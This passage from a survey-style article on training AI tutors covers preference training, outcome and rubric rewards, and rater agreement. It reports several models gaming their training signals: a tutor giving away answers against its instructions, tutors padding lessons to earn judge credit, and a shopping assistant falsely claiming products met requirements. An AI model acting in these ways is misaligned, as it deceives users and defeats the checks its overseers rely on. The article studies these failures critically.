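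Sparrow's searches were also meant to help raters judge facts. Raters saw a web passage beside each answer that used a search and could check whether it supported the claim. A version of Sparrow trained only to imitate good replies gave plausible, supported answers in 57% of the turns where it cited evidence. Letting the reward models choose among eight candidate replies raised this to 76%. Adding reinforcement learning brought it to 78%, a further gain within the margin of error, so the raters' judgements helped here mainly through the selection of replies. The same selection raised the original prompted model only from 70% to 71%, although that model also began citing evidence much more often.

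*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) applies similar reasoning to faults within a long reply. People find it hard to say which of two answers is better overall when each has different problems, and a single score for a long text provides little information for training. The paper therefore has people mark which parts of a reply have which kinds of fault, and trains a separate reward model for each kind.

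In tutoring, one reply might ask a good question but contain a wrong number, while another has the right numbers but gives away the answer. An overall choice between them doesn't record which fault decided it. Scoring each quality separately records this, and lets a developer change the weights of the scores without collecting new labels. Somebody still has to choose those weights, and annotators in Petukhova and Kochmar's later tutoring work sometimes disagreed with the weights the researchers had set.

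### A professor's style

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *PERSA*, trained small models to give feedback on programming exercises in the style of one professor. Their main dataset had 200 student programs with the professor's comments. The models first learned to imitate the comments, then went through reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on preference pairs, in which the preferred feedback was typically the professor's. The researchers also ran each stage alone, so they can separate the effects of imitation and preference training. The style score below is the average probability, according to a classifier, that the professor wrote the feedback. Word overlap compares the model's feedback with the professor's comments on the same program.

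| Llama-3.2-3B | Style score | Word overlap (BLEU-4) | Correct verdict on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.0 | 1.5 | 98% |
| Imitation only | 82.0 | 64.7 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.0 | 40.0 | 98% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 95.8 | 100% |

Imitation alone accounts for 68 of the 82 points gained in style, and preference training adds the other 14. Without imitation first, preference training gains only 46 points. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which training reweights the starting model's own replies. The original model almost never wrote like the professor, so reinforcement learning had few replies in that style to reward. The gain from preference training also depends on the model, since DPO scored 12 points higher than imitation on Llama but only one point higher on Google's Gemma-2.

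These numbers should be read with some caution. An overlap of 95.8 means the model reproduced the professor's comments almost word for word on programs it hadn't seen. This is hard to explain, because Ranjan and colleagues report that no test comment closely resembled a training comment. The original model's style score is 14.0 in one comparison and 34.8 in another, apparently for the same model and data. The trained model won 90% of comparisons with the original, but the judge was the reward model used to train it.

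In a blind comparison, 12 instructors preferred the trained model's feedback to the original model's 83.6% of the time and preferred the original's 1.8% of the time. These percentages fit a total of 55 comparisons. The instructors didn't compare the trained model with the model trained by imitation alone, so these results reflect both training stages together.

The instructors saw no overall difference in how much of the answer the two models gave away. Each model gave away more in 27.3% of cases, and the rest were ties. One published example shows why the professor's style might not prevent this. A student's program searches a list before reading it in. The trained model praises the student's progress, explains the cause of the error, supplies the corrected line of code and suggests cases to test. This may be exactly how the professor writes, and it may be good feedback, but the student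 no longer has to find the fix. Ranjan and colleagues leave to future work whether students can repair their programs after reading the feedback and whether they repeat the mistake.

### Characters under pressure

A model might learn a style and then drop it as soon as a user pushes back. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested this with 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one, one that puts human flourishing first and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, told to embody these statements, wrote the preferred replies. The small model being trained wrote the rejected replies without that instruction. After DPO on these pairs, the small model wrote 12,000 texts in character. Most were reflections on its own values, and 2,000 were conversations with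 a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it to imitate these texts.

The researchers tried to make each model drop its character, for example by telling it to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Models given the character only as a system instruction often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models stayed in character better on average, and better still after both stages of training.

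A second test put pressure on the character without saying so. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." A classifier guessed which of the 11 characters had written the second reply. Its accuracy, measured by an F1 score with a maximum of 1, was already fairly high after DPO alone and rose after the imitation stage:

| Model | After DPO | After DPO and imitation |
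|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of preference pairs, which may give a model the character, from those of imitation, which may make it last. The DPO stage included a small reward for imitating the preferred replies, and Maiya and colleagues report no model trained by imitation alone. The conversations in the second stage also ran for ten turns, while each preference pair covered only one, so the improvement on a second turn may come partly from practice with longer conversations. A tutor trained on single replies could have the same weakness on later turns, when a student keeps asking for the answer.

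Some evidence suggests that the characters affected more than tone. The malicious character is described as giving advice that may mislead, and after Llama was trained for this character, its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 59% to 42%, even though the questions look little like the training conversations. On a broader knowledge test, Llama's accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, but Qwen's barely changed. The training replies included subtly wrong answers to factual questions, so the models may have learned to give wrong answers without any wider malicious aim.

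The character devoted to human flourishing comes closest to the problem of teaching. A classifier can recognize replies that tell hard truths and mention people's long-term interests, but the experiment didn't test whether users who follow the advice flourish. A developer could use the same method to train a tutor that sounds patient and curious about students' reasoning. The tutor might keep this manner under pressure without its students learning any more.

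### Does success have to show in the reply?

The objectives can be sorted by what an evaluator would have to see in order to judge them.

| Objective | What the evaluator needs to see | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| One professor's style | The reply and examples of the style | Large rise in style score |
| A character | The reply | Usually survives pressure |
| A named rule | The conversation | Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of attempts, but five rules did not improve |
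| Support for factual claims | The reply and its source | 78% of answers with evidence plausible and supported |
| Even treatment of social groups | Many replies together | Bias rose on some tests |
| A student's later competence | The student's later work | Not measured in these experiments |

The clearest successes are at the top of the table, which supports the idea that visible objectives are easier to train. But visibility isn't enough, since Sparrow's training didn't reduce insults, which are easy to see. Raters can also miss flaws they could easily find. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. Sparrow's developers made mistakes too. When they discussed a conversation about finding a boyfriend, one of them wrongly thought Sparrow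 had assumed the user's gender, and the colleague who corrected the mistake overlooked a different flaw.

Raters' knowledge matters as well. On one test, Bai and colleagues' reward model made its worst error on an example about American elections, strongly favouring a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors over a reply that admitted not knowing. The researchers had written this example themselves, so it was unlike the model's training data, but a rater who didn't know the number could easily make the same choice.

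Preference training can fail on an objective that raters can't judge from a single reply, such as avoiding social bias. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. After reinforcement learning, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test, where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. On ambiguous questions in another test, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.10, though much of this increase seems to have come from fewer "I don't know" answers. Glaese and colleagues therefore describe their methods as limited to harms that raters can detect in individual cases without much help.

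This is weaker evidence against training for hidden objectives than it first appears, because nobody asked the raters to judge the overall balance of Sparrow's answers. The experiment shows that a neglected objective can get worse, but not that preference data couldn't have improved it. A developer could show raters a hundred answers about scientists from each of two models and ask which set was more balanced. The setup of the comparison partly determines what raters can see, just as showing web passages helped Sparrow's raters judge factual claims.

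Similarly, in tutoring, an evaluator who sees the student's next few messages knows more than one who sees only the hint, and one who sees the results of next week's test knows more still. Some parts of good teaching are visible in the reply itself, such as whether it gives away the answer, gets the facts right or addresses the student's mistake. Comparisons can train these parts much as they train style or rule-following. To train the other parts, a developer needs data on how the student does later, and can use that data directly as a reward.

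Developers could also use later results to choose the teacher. In both the professor's feedback and the character experiment, the preferred replies came mostly from one source and the rejected replies from another. Pukdee and colleagues showed that a score learned from such data measures roughly how much a reply resembles the preferred source. That resemblance is the objective when training for style or character, but its value for teaching depends on how well the source teaches. A developer could measure which human tutors' students learn most and train a model to resemble those tutors. The data would then include evidence of learning without anyone having to judge how much each reply taught. This would fail if the tutors succeed for reasons that aren't in their messages, such as their students' trust.

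## Experiments with rewards from student outcomes and explicit criteria

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to comparisons supplies it, but a developer can also compute it from a test result or a written list of criteria. If the test or the list measures the right thing, nobody has to guess which reply will help the student. In most tutoring experiments so far, language models have acted as the students who take the test and the judges who apply the criteria.

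### A tutor rewarded for its student's answers

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to tutor a simulated student on maths problems. Each training run covered about a fifth of a set of 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B played the student and could solve about a quarter of the problems unaided. Training on each problem went as follows:

1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about the problem, each up to 16 turns long. The student opens with an attempt on about half of the problems, and the tutor speaks first on the rest.
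2. After each conversation, the student writes eight full solutions with the conversation still in view. The share that reach the right answer is the solve rate, r_sol.
3. A judge model checks whether the tutor gave away too much, and whether its messages were short, natural and left most of the talking to the student. It answers each question twice. If all four verdicts are favourable, r_ped is 1; otherwise it is 0.
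4. The conversation's reward is r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

The penalty λ therefore applies only to rejected conversations. Suppose a tutor works through most of a problem, the judge rejects the conversation, and six of the student's eight solutions are right. In another conversation, the tutor only asks questions, the judge accepts it, and four of the eight are right. At λ = 0, the rejected conversation scores 0.75 and the accepted one 0.5, so training favours the tutor that did most of the student's work. The two tie at λ = 0.25. At λ = 0.5, the rejected conversation scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, below the accepted one's 0.5. When λ exceeds 1, every rejected conversation scores below every accepted one, however well the student does.

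The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the eight conversations from each conversation's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a reward of 0.5 becomes +0.5 and a reward of 0.25 becomes −0.75. The algorithm makes the tutor's messages in a conversation more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

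Zhao and colleagues' theorem showed what a model can lose when it learns only the order of its options. A numerical reward also records the size of the difference, but dividing rewards by their standard deviation discards some of that information. If half of the conversations earn 0.5 and half earn 0.625, the normalized rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half had earned 0 and half 1. A problem where tutoring makes little difference can therefore affect training as much as one where it makes a large difference.

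The table shows results on 500 new problems with the same simulated student. A judge from a different model family, Gemma 3 27B, decided whether the tutor had leaked the answer.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Outcome reward, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Outcome reward, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
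| Outcome reward, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Preference-trained baseline (MDPO) | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer in nine conversations out of ten, despite an instruction in its prompt never to do so. With λ = 0.75, it more than doubled the original model's gain and leaked the answer about a third as often as that model. The trade-off between gain and leakage isn't smooth, since the tutor trained at λ = 1.25 did better on both than the one trained at λ = 1. Chance differences between training runs may therefore account for several points.

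MDPO is a version of DPO for whole conversations. Its 36,000 preference pairs were labeled without human preferences, by using the same reward to pick the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. The labels recorded the intended objective, but the tutor's gain rose by only five points and it leaked slightly more. The pairs came from roughly 24,000 conversations, compared with about 16,000 for a reinforcement learning run, so MDPO didn't lack data. But all its conversations came from the original tutor, whereas reinforcement learning kept producing new ones as the tutor changed. The pairs also left out how much better the preferred conversation was. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't test these differences separately. On MathTutorBench, an outside set of tutoring tasks, the MDPO tutor scored almost exactly the same as the original model, which suggests that this training was too weak to change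 much.

### Why the table doesn't rank tutors for real students

The simulated student answers the same problem it has just discussed, and it can still see the conversation. If the tutor has said that the answer is 5, the student can copy it, so the gain in solve rate is not a learning gain. LearnLM may have gained only 4.3 points because it withholds too much from students who need direct guidance, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest, or because this test gives little credit for the kind of help it provides. Unlike the other trained tutors, LearnLM had not practised with this simulated student on this kind of problem.

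The student model is also prompted to expect a test and cooperate with the teacher. Its network never changes, so everything it "learns" is in the transcript. Unlike a real student, it can't forget a hint by the following week or give up on its homework. A somewhat better test would be to discuss 3x + 5 = 20 with the student and then ask it to solve 4x + 7 = 31. It could no longer copy "x = 5", although it could still imitate a full worked solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of transfer, and that they have not tried the tutor with real students.

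Even one of the conversations they present as good tutoring reaches a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the square key would have given 6,561. The tutor trained at λ = 0.75 leads the student to 81, says 81 is correct, reminds him that it isn't giving the answer away, and congratulates him on working it out. The judge's instructions cover leakage and style, so only the solve rate could have penalized this mistake.

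### Combining several teaching rewards

A pass-or-fail verdict also leaves out much of what teachers look for. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored each conversation on eight qualities: accuracy, control of answer leakage, completeness, manageable amounts of information, Socratic guidance, prompting students to reflect, adaptation to the student, and emotional support. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 803,000 annotations written by Gemini 3 Pro. The judge also received the simulated student's profile and knowledge, which supplied some of the hidden context.

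If the tutor failed to complete the lesson, all eight scores became zero. Otherwise, Chang and colleagues averaged the scores on the criteria for each quality and rounded the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that very small differences would not affect training. They then standardized the scores for each quality across eight conversations with the same student about the same problem, and averaged each conversation's eight standardized scores.

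Suppose there are only two qualities and two conversations. The first conversation scores 0.9 for guidance and 0.5 for leakage control, and the second scores 0.1 and 0.7. The plain averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the first conversation is ahead. After standardization, each conversation has +1 for one quality and −1 for the other, so they tie. Standardization prevents a quality with widely spread scores from dominating training, but it also lets a small difference in leakage control cancel out a large difference in guidance, which a teacher might not want.

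Reinforcement learning raised the tutor's average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but it also lengthened the conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. More rounds probably gave the tutor more chances to earn credit for guiding questions and reflection. The researchers added a penalty for extra turns that lowered a conversation's score for any quality by at most 0.1. In the final version, the penalty cut the average length from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. It may have had such a large effect because, when all eight conversations earn the same rounded score, length is the only difference left and standardization magnifies it. The average score rose to 92.9, while the score for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6. Either the shorter conversations lost some useful guidance, or the judge had been giving credit for length.

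The training judge supplied all those scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in training, gave the trained tutor 84.2 and the original model 69.1. Experienced teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred the trained tutor in 64% of comparisons and the original in 31%. This is better evidence than the automatic scores, although the students in the conversations were still simulated. But the teachers preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor by 52% to 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor by 56% to 38%. Both were larger general-purpose models prompted to teach Socratically, so a detailed teaching reward did not make up for the difference between the underlying models.

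### Which turn deserves the credit

Both training methods calculate one result for a whole conversation and apply it equally to everything the tutor said. Suppose the tutor asks a question in its second message that exposes the student's misconception, then confuses her in its fourth by calling a correct step a mistake. If she still solves the problem, training reinforces both messages. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Over many conversations, false corrections should lower the average reward and become less common, but the algorithm needs a lot of data to distinguish their effect from that of helpful messages.

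A developer can instead score each message as soon as the student responds, as Scarlatos and colleagues did by predicting the next answer. The training signal then comes much sooner after the message that caused it. Adak and colleagues write in their survey of tutoring research that frequent scores are easier for a model to learn from but also easier to game, while delayed results measure learning more directly but are noisier and often depend on a simulator.

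The survey also describes work by Shi and colleagues that estimates a message's contribution by simulating what happens afterwards. In the simplest version, a developer simulates the rest of the conversation several times from just before a message and several times from just after it, then credits the message with the difference in average solve rate. If the average rises from 0.40 to 0.65, the message gets a credit of 0.25. If it falls to 0.60 after the next exchange, that exchange gets −0.05. These credits add up to the total change over the conversation, so a tutor can't get more credit by stretching the same progress over extra turns. But every message requires many simulated conversations, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on how realistic the simulated student is.

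With a real student, nobody can replay the conversation from the third message. This is a bigger problem if the reward comes from an exam months later, after hundreds of messages, several lessons and perhaps some help from a parent. Training fewer decisions is one way to reduce the problem. Adak and colleagues report that Chung and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose which practice problem a student should see next, while a language model provided the tutoring. After five months in a high school, students taught this way did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed sequence of problems. The experiment shows that adapting the sequence to students' responses can help them learn, but it did not use exam results to train what the tutor says.

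### Judging after the consequences

Comparisons can also include outcomes if evaluators see them before choosing. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary RLHF, using a shopping assistant as the main example. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, when only the assistant can see the features of the three available televisions. An evaluator giving immediate feedback compares two conversations as soon as they end, while one giving hindsight feedback first learns whether the item the customer bought met the requirement.

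A language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training, and immediate and hindsight feedback each produced 10,000 comparisons. With immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose during training, but customers made worse purchases. In one example, no television had 8K resolution. The assistant trained with immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight feedback told the customer that none met the requirement.

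Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. The value of the outcome was −1 if the person bought an item that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
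|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. The difference is large, but the study had only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistants' replies were written in advance, so ten people saw the same material in each condition. The results are therefore less certain than those of 200 independent trials. Some evidence suggests that the effect of the training carried over to other tasks. The hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up claims, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback.

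A tutor could have the same fault as the first shopping assistant. A clear, full solution makes a student feel that she understands, but she might rate it differently after failing a similar problem the next day. A simple change would be to collect ratings after that second problem. In simulations of an assistant that recommends online courses, Liang and colleagues also found that immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the value of people's choices, while hindsight feedback raised that value.

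But their method tolerates inaccurate simulated outcomes only if the assistant's reply doesn't influence them, a condition that is hard to meet in tutoring. The assistant's reply doesn't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so the assistant gains nothing by lying about it. What a student can do tomorrow, however, depends on what the tutor says today. A simulation of her test must therefore take the conversation into account, and a tutor can learn to say whatever makes the simulated student do well, a problem that real test results avoid.

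### Checklists as rewards

When no outcome is available, a developer can have a judge check each reply against written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this in medicine and science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a checklist, or rubric, of 7 to 20 items. It labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model then acted as the judge. One version of the reward is

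r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the reply satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the item's weight. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the other version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This second version did best overall.

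The table shows how models trained on about 3,500 medical questions scored on 1,000 others. Doctors had written the rubrics for the test.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
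| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over unaided marking came from giving the judge information about a good answer, in whatever form. A rubric added about four points to the judge's result with the reference answer alone, and a rubric written without that answer added almost nothing. In the wider experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than rubrics written for each question. Specific criteria would probably work better in tutoring too, where "identifies the error" is much harder to apply than "notices that the student added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it".

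These results don't show that rubrics are better than comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with other scores from a language model, not with a reward model trained on preference data. In the wider experiments, the judge used in training also graded the medical test. But the rubric-trained models also did better on multiple-choice science questions, which take little judgement to grade.

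Developers can combine a rubric with an automatic check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues that the two complement each other because a check on the final answer gives no information about the reasoning behind it. The reward r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ is a simple example, in which a program checks the student's answer and a judge checks the teaching. In the calculator problem, though, both parts would have needed to work together to catch a polite, well-paced lesson with the wrong answer.

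### Proxies that training can exploit

Rewards from student outcomes and explicit criteria may merely replace one proxy with another. A model can learn to exploit a simulated student or a judge, just as it can exploit evaluators' mistakes in preference training. The evidence supports this concern. Without a penalty, the tutor rewarded for its student's answers learned to disclose them, and tutors with low penalties also broke problems into fragments as small as "2 + 3 = ?". The tutor trained on eight teaching qualities learned to prolong the lesson.

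Simulated students also seem to make tutoring too easy. Adak and colleagues report that teachers who tutored simulated students found their attentiveness, language and emotions unrealistic, and that comparisons with real learners showed differences in the mistakes they make and how they learn. Chang and colleagues had a language model label the behaviour of three simulated students, each in 500 conversations. Two showed no frustration or disengagement, and the third, which the researchers had designed to be more realistic, showed it in 2.9% of its turns. Training a tutor on students who never get frustrated gives it little incentive to learn when to stop withholding the answer.

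To guard against the judge's mistakes, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues required four favourable verdicts. If the judge wrongly accepted a bad conversation 30% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, all four verdicts would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But one model gave all four, so its mistakes were probably far from independent, and it came from the same family as the tutor. The rule would also reject about a third of good conversations if the judge correctly accepted them 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent. Testing with a different judge was a better precaution, because it could reveal whether the tutor had merely learned to produce what the first judge tended to accept.

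Chang and colleagues tested their tutor with two other simulated students, and it still scored 11 to 15 points higher than the original model. This makes it less likely that the tutor had learned tricks that work on only one simulator, but the same judge gave the scores, and all three students were language models. In another test, experts saw a real student's reply beside a simulated one and identified the real reply 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But a single convincing reply is little evidence that the simulated student would respond to a hint and to a full solution as a real student would, which matters more for training.

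The researchers also compared the judge with experienced teachers on 300 pairs of conversations. It agreed with them on 82% of all pairs and on 69% of those where another model had found little difference in quality. Training may often involve such close comparisons, because the same tutor produces all eight conversations about a problem. The reward model from MathTutorBench agreed with the teachers on only 51% of pairs, which is about chance. This may be because it scores single messages, but the result shows that a judge's success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

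### Whose criteria?

Explicit criteria still depend on someone's preferences. A developer has to choose λ, and can't tell from the solve rate whether five more correct answers are worth ten more leaks. The judge used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rejected tutors that did most of the talking, which rules out a good short lecture. Even a real exam reflects a decision about what students should be able to do.

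The weights in a rubric also affect which answers training favours. Suppose a tutoring rubric gives 1.0 for identifying the student's error, 0.7 for asking her to take the next step, 0.9 for not stating the answer and 0.3 for an encouraging tone. A friendly full solution that identifies the error earns 1.3 of the 2.9 points available, or 0.45. A curt "What could you do next?" earns 1.6, or 0.55. If the weight for not stating the answer is 0.25 instead of 0.9, the full solution scores 0.58 and the curt question 0.42. The judge's findings are the same in both cases, but training would now favour the full solution.

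Written criteria do make such choices easier to see and dispute. A teacher can object to a weight of 0.25, whereas the equivalent judgement in an ordinary reward model is spread over millions of parameters. Preference data could also help set the weights. If teachers compared a few hundred pairs of replies, a developer could put the rubric's weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula and find the weights that best predict the teachers' choices. With only four weights to estimate, this would take far less data than training a reward model from scratch. The weights would still reflect any mistaken beliefs the teachers share.

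## Rater studies: how far evaluators agree on good teaching

Fitting a reward model or a rubric's weights to teachers' choices works best when the teachers tend to choose alike. Researchers have measured how much teachers agree, but the results are easy to misread, because two people who give the same verdict three times out of four may share a clear standard or almost none.

### Agreement beyond chance

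Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues (2026), in *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, asked science teachers in the Basque Country to judge physics questions that language models had written for secondary-school students. For 90 of the questions, two teachers independently decided whether students could reasonably answer them, and they agreed 74.4% of the time. The counts behind that figure, shown below, were calculated from the published coefficients. A and B are the two sets of verdicts.

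| | B: answerable | B: not answerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answerable | 63 | 14 | 77 |
| A: not answerable | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 72 | 18 | 90 |

A accepted 85.6% of the questions and B accepted 80%. If they had given verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said yes 68.4% of the time and no 2.9% of the time, so they would have agreed on 71.3% of the questions by luck. Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement, p_o, with this chance agreement, p_e:

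κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.744 − 0.713)/(1 − 0.713) = 0.109.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each teacher had accepted half the questions, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74.4% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.49.

Low kappa alongside high raw agreement is known as the kappa paradox. Uçar and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes verdicts. Here chance agreement is 28.5% and AC1 is 0.643, which is higher than kappa. For training data, kappa is the more useful warning, because both teachers rejected only four of the 27 questions that at least one of them rejected. A model trained on these labels could learn that most questions are fine, but not much about which ones aren't.

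Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the questions. Alpha is also 0.109 here. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones. Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to more than two raters. For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters.

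All these coefficients depend on the material as well as the raters. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one pair of summaries that split its annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they all agreed. A developer could get excellent agreement on tutoring replies by having raters compare good hints with nonsense.

### Experienced teachers, different answers

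The largest of these studies took place in a university course for learners of English. For *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) collected 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 students, who could open automatic comments on their language errors. Four English teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, rated 581 of the comments against a rubric.

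The teachers agreed fairly well on whether the correction was valid (α = 0.70), whether the comment was factually correct (0.65), and whether it explained what was wrong and why (0.61). Agreement was lower on overall quality (0.45) and relevance to the error (0.30). It was −0.004 on whether the comment told the student what to do, but this is another case of the kappa paradox, since the teachers answered yes at least 99% of the time and never answered no on the same comment.

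The teachers' disagreement about whether a comment was comprehensible is harder to dismiss. Alpha was 0.04 overall, but it rose with the student's level of English, from −0.18 for elementary learners to 0.17 for intermediate and 0.39 for upper-intermediate learners. The teachers may have had different ideas of what a weak learner can understand. When they reviewed some of their disagreements, each stood by the original rating and gave a reason for it, so Coyne and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement came from different views about teaching.

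Students could also like or dislike a comment. On average, teachers rated the overall quality of liked comments 4.12 out of 5 and disliked ones 3.83. The researchers found no significant relation between the teachers' ratings and students' reactions, and concluded that the two measure different things. That may be true, and it would fit the split between expert reviewers and role-played learners in Google's LearnLM study, but students recorded only 45 dislikes in the whole course, too few to rule out a moderate relation. Teachers and students also agreed on which of the three feedback systems was worst. That system got the teachers' lowest marks and the smallest share of likes, though the share was still 90%.

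The Basque teachers also agreed less when they had to use their own judgement of teaching. They said whether they would use each question in class as it was, with changes, or not at all, and gave the same answer for 36 of the 63 questions that both called answerable (κ = 0.23). A teacher giving a preference label makes a similar judgement, which may reasonably depend on the class she has in mind.

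### Narrower questions and trained raters

Agreement is usually higher when raters prepare together and judge more specific qualities. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to grade tutors' replies to mistakes in mathematics. The six organizers labelled whether a reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made the next step clear. They discussed their disagreements before labelling more replies.

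In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two graduate students in education rated 600 answers to questions in online course forums. The pair practised on 20 answers with one of the researchers, who revised the rubric wherever it caused confusion. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.81 after 80 answers and 0.78 at the end. In *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), three researchers in AI and education refined their rubric in four workshops before labelling 180 tutor turns.

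| Raters | Preparation | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science teachers (Uçar and colleagues) | Written guidelines | Whether they would use a question | κ = 0.23 |
| English teachers (Coyne and colleagues) | Written rubric | Overall quality of a comment | α = 0.45 |
| The same English teachers | The same rubric | Whether a comment was factually correct | α = 0.65 |
| Competition organizers (Kochmar and colleagues) | Shared labelling scheme | Four qualities of a reply to a mistake | Fleiss' κ = 0.64 |
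| Education graduate students (Li and colleagues) | Joint practice and a revised rubric | Teaching skill on a scale from 0 to 2 | ICC = 0.78 |
| Researchers (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues) | Four workshops | Whether a turn set a useful next step | α = 0.81 |
| The same researchers | The same workshops | Whether a turn leaked the answer | α = 0.93 |

The table can't show how much training helps, because the raters, material and coefficients also vary. The best evidence that agreement depends on the question comes from the English teachers, whose agreement ranged from about zero to 0.70 on the same comments. Raters may agree even more on questions about what a student did. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), two people rated programming feedback with an average kappa of 0.76 on its quality and 0.89 on whether the student used it, though they rated only 20 interactions for each.

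*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing raters of different expertise on the same question. Its benchmark contains situations in which a tutor might harm learning, for example by giving away an answer, and raters judged whether each situation really involved the risk assigned to it. Doctoral students with teaching experience had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 on single exchanges and 0.71 on longer conversations, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for crowd workers with science or engineering degrees. Hazra and colleagues suggest that conversations are harder to judge because raters must decide when the risk appears and whether the early turns were legitimate scaffolding.

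Crowd workers agreed slightly less than experts, and some of the difference may reflect the simpler definitions and labels they received. Undergraduates had the highest agreement, 0.83 and 0.79, but they had the easier task of checking only whether the science was sound and the student's question realistic. All these figures measure agreement about the test material. When two doctoral students labelled actual tutor responses as safe, unsafe or unsure, their kappa was 0.76.

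### Four sources of disagreement

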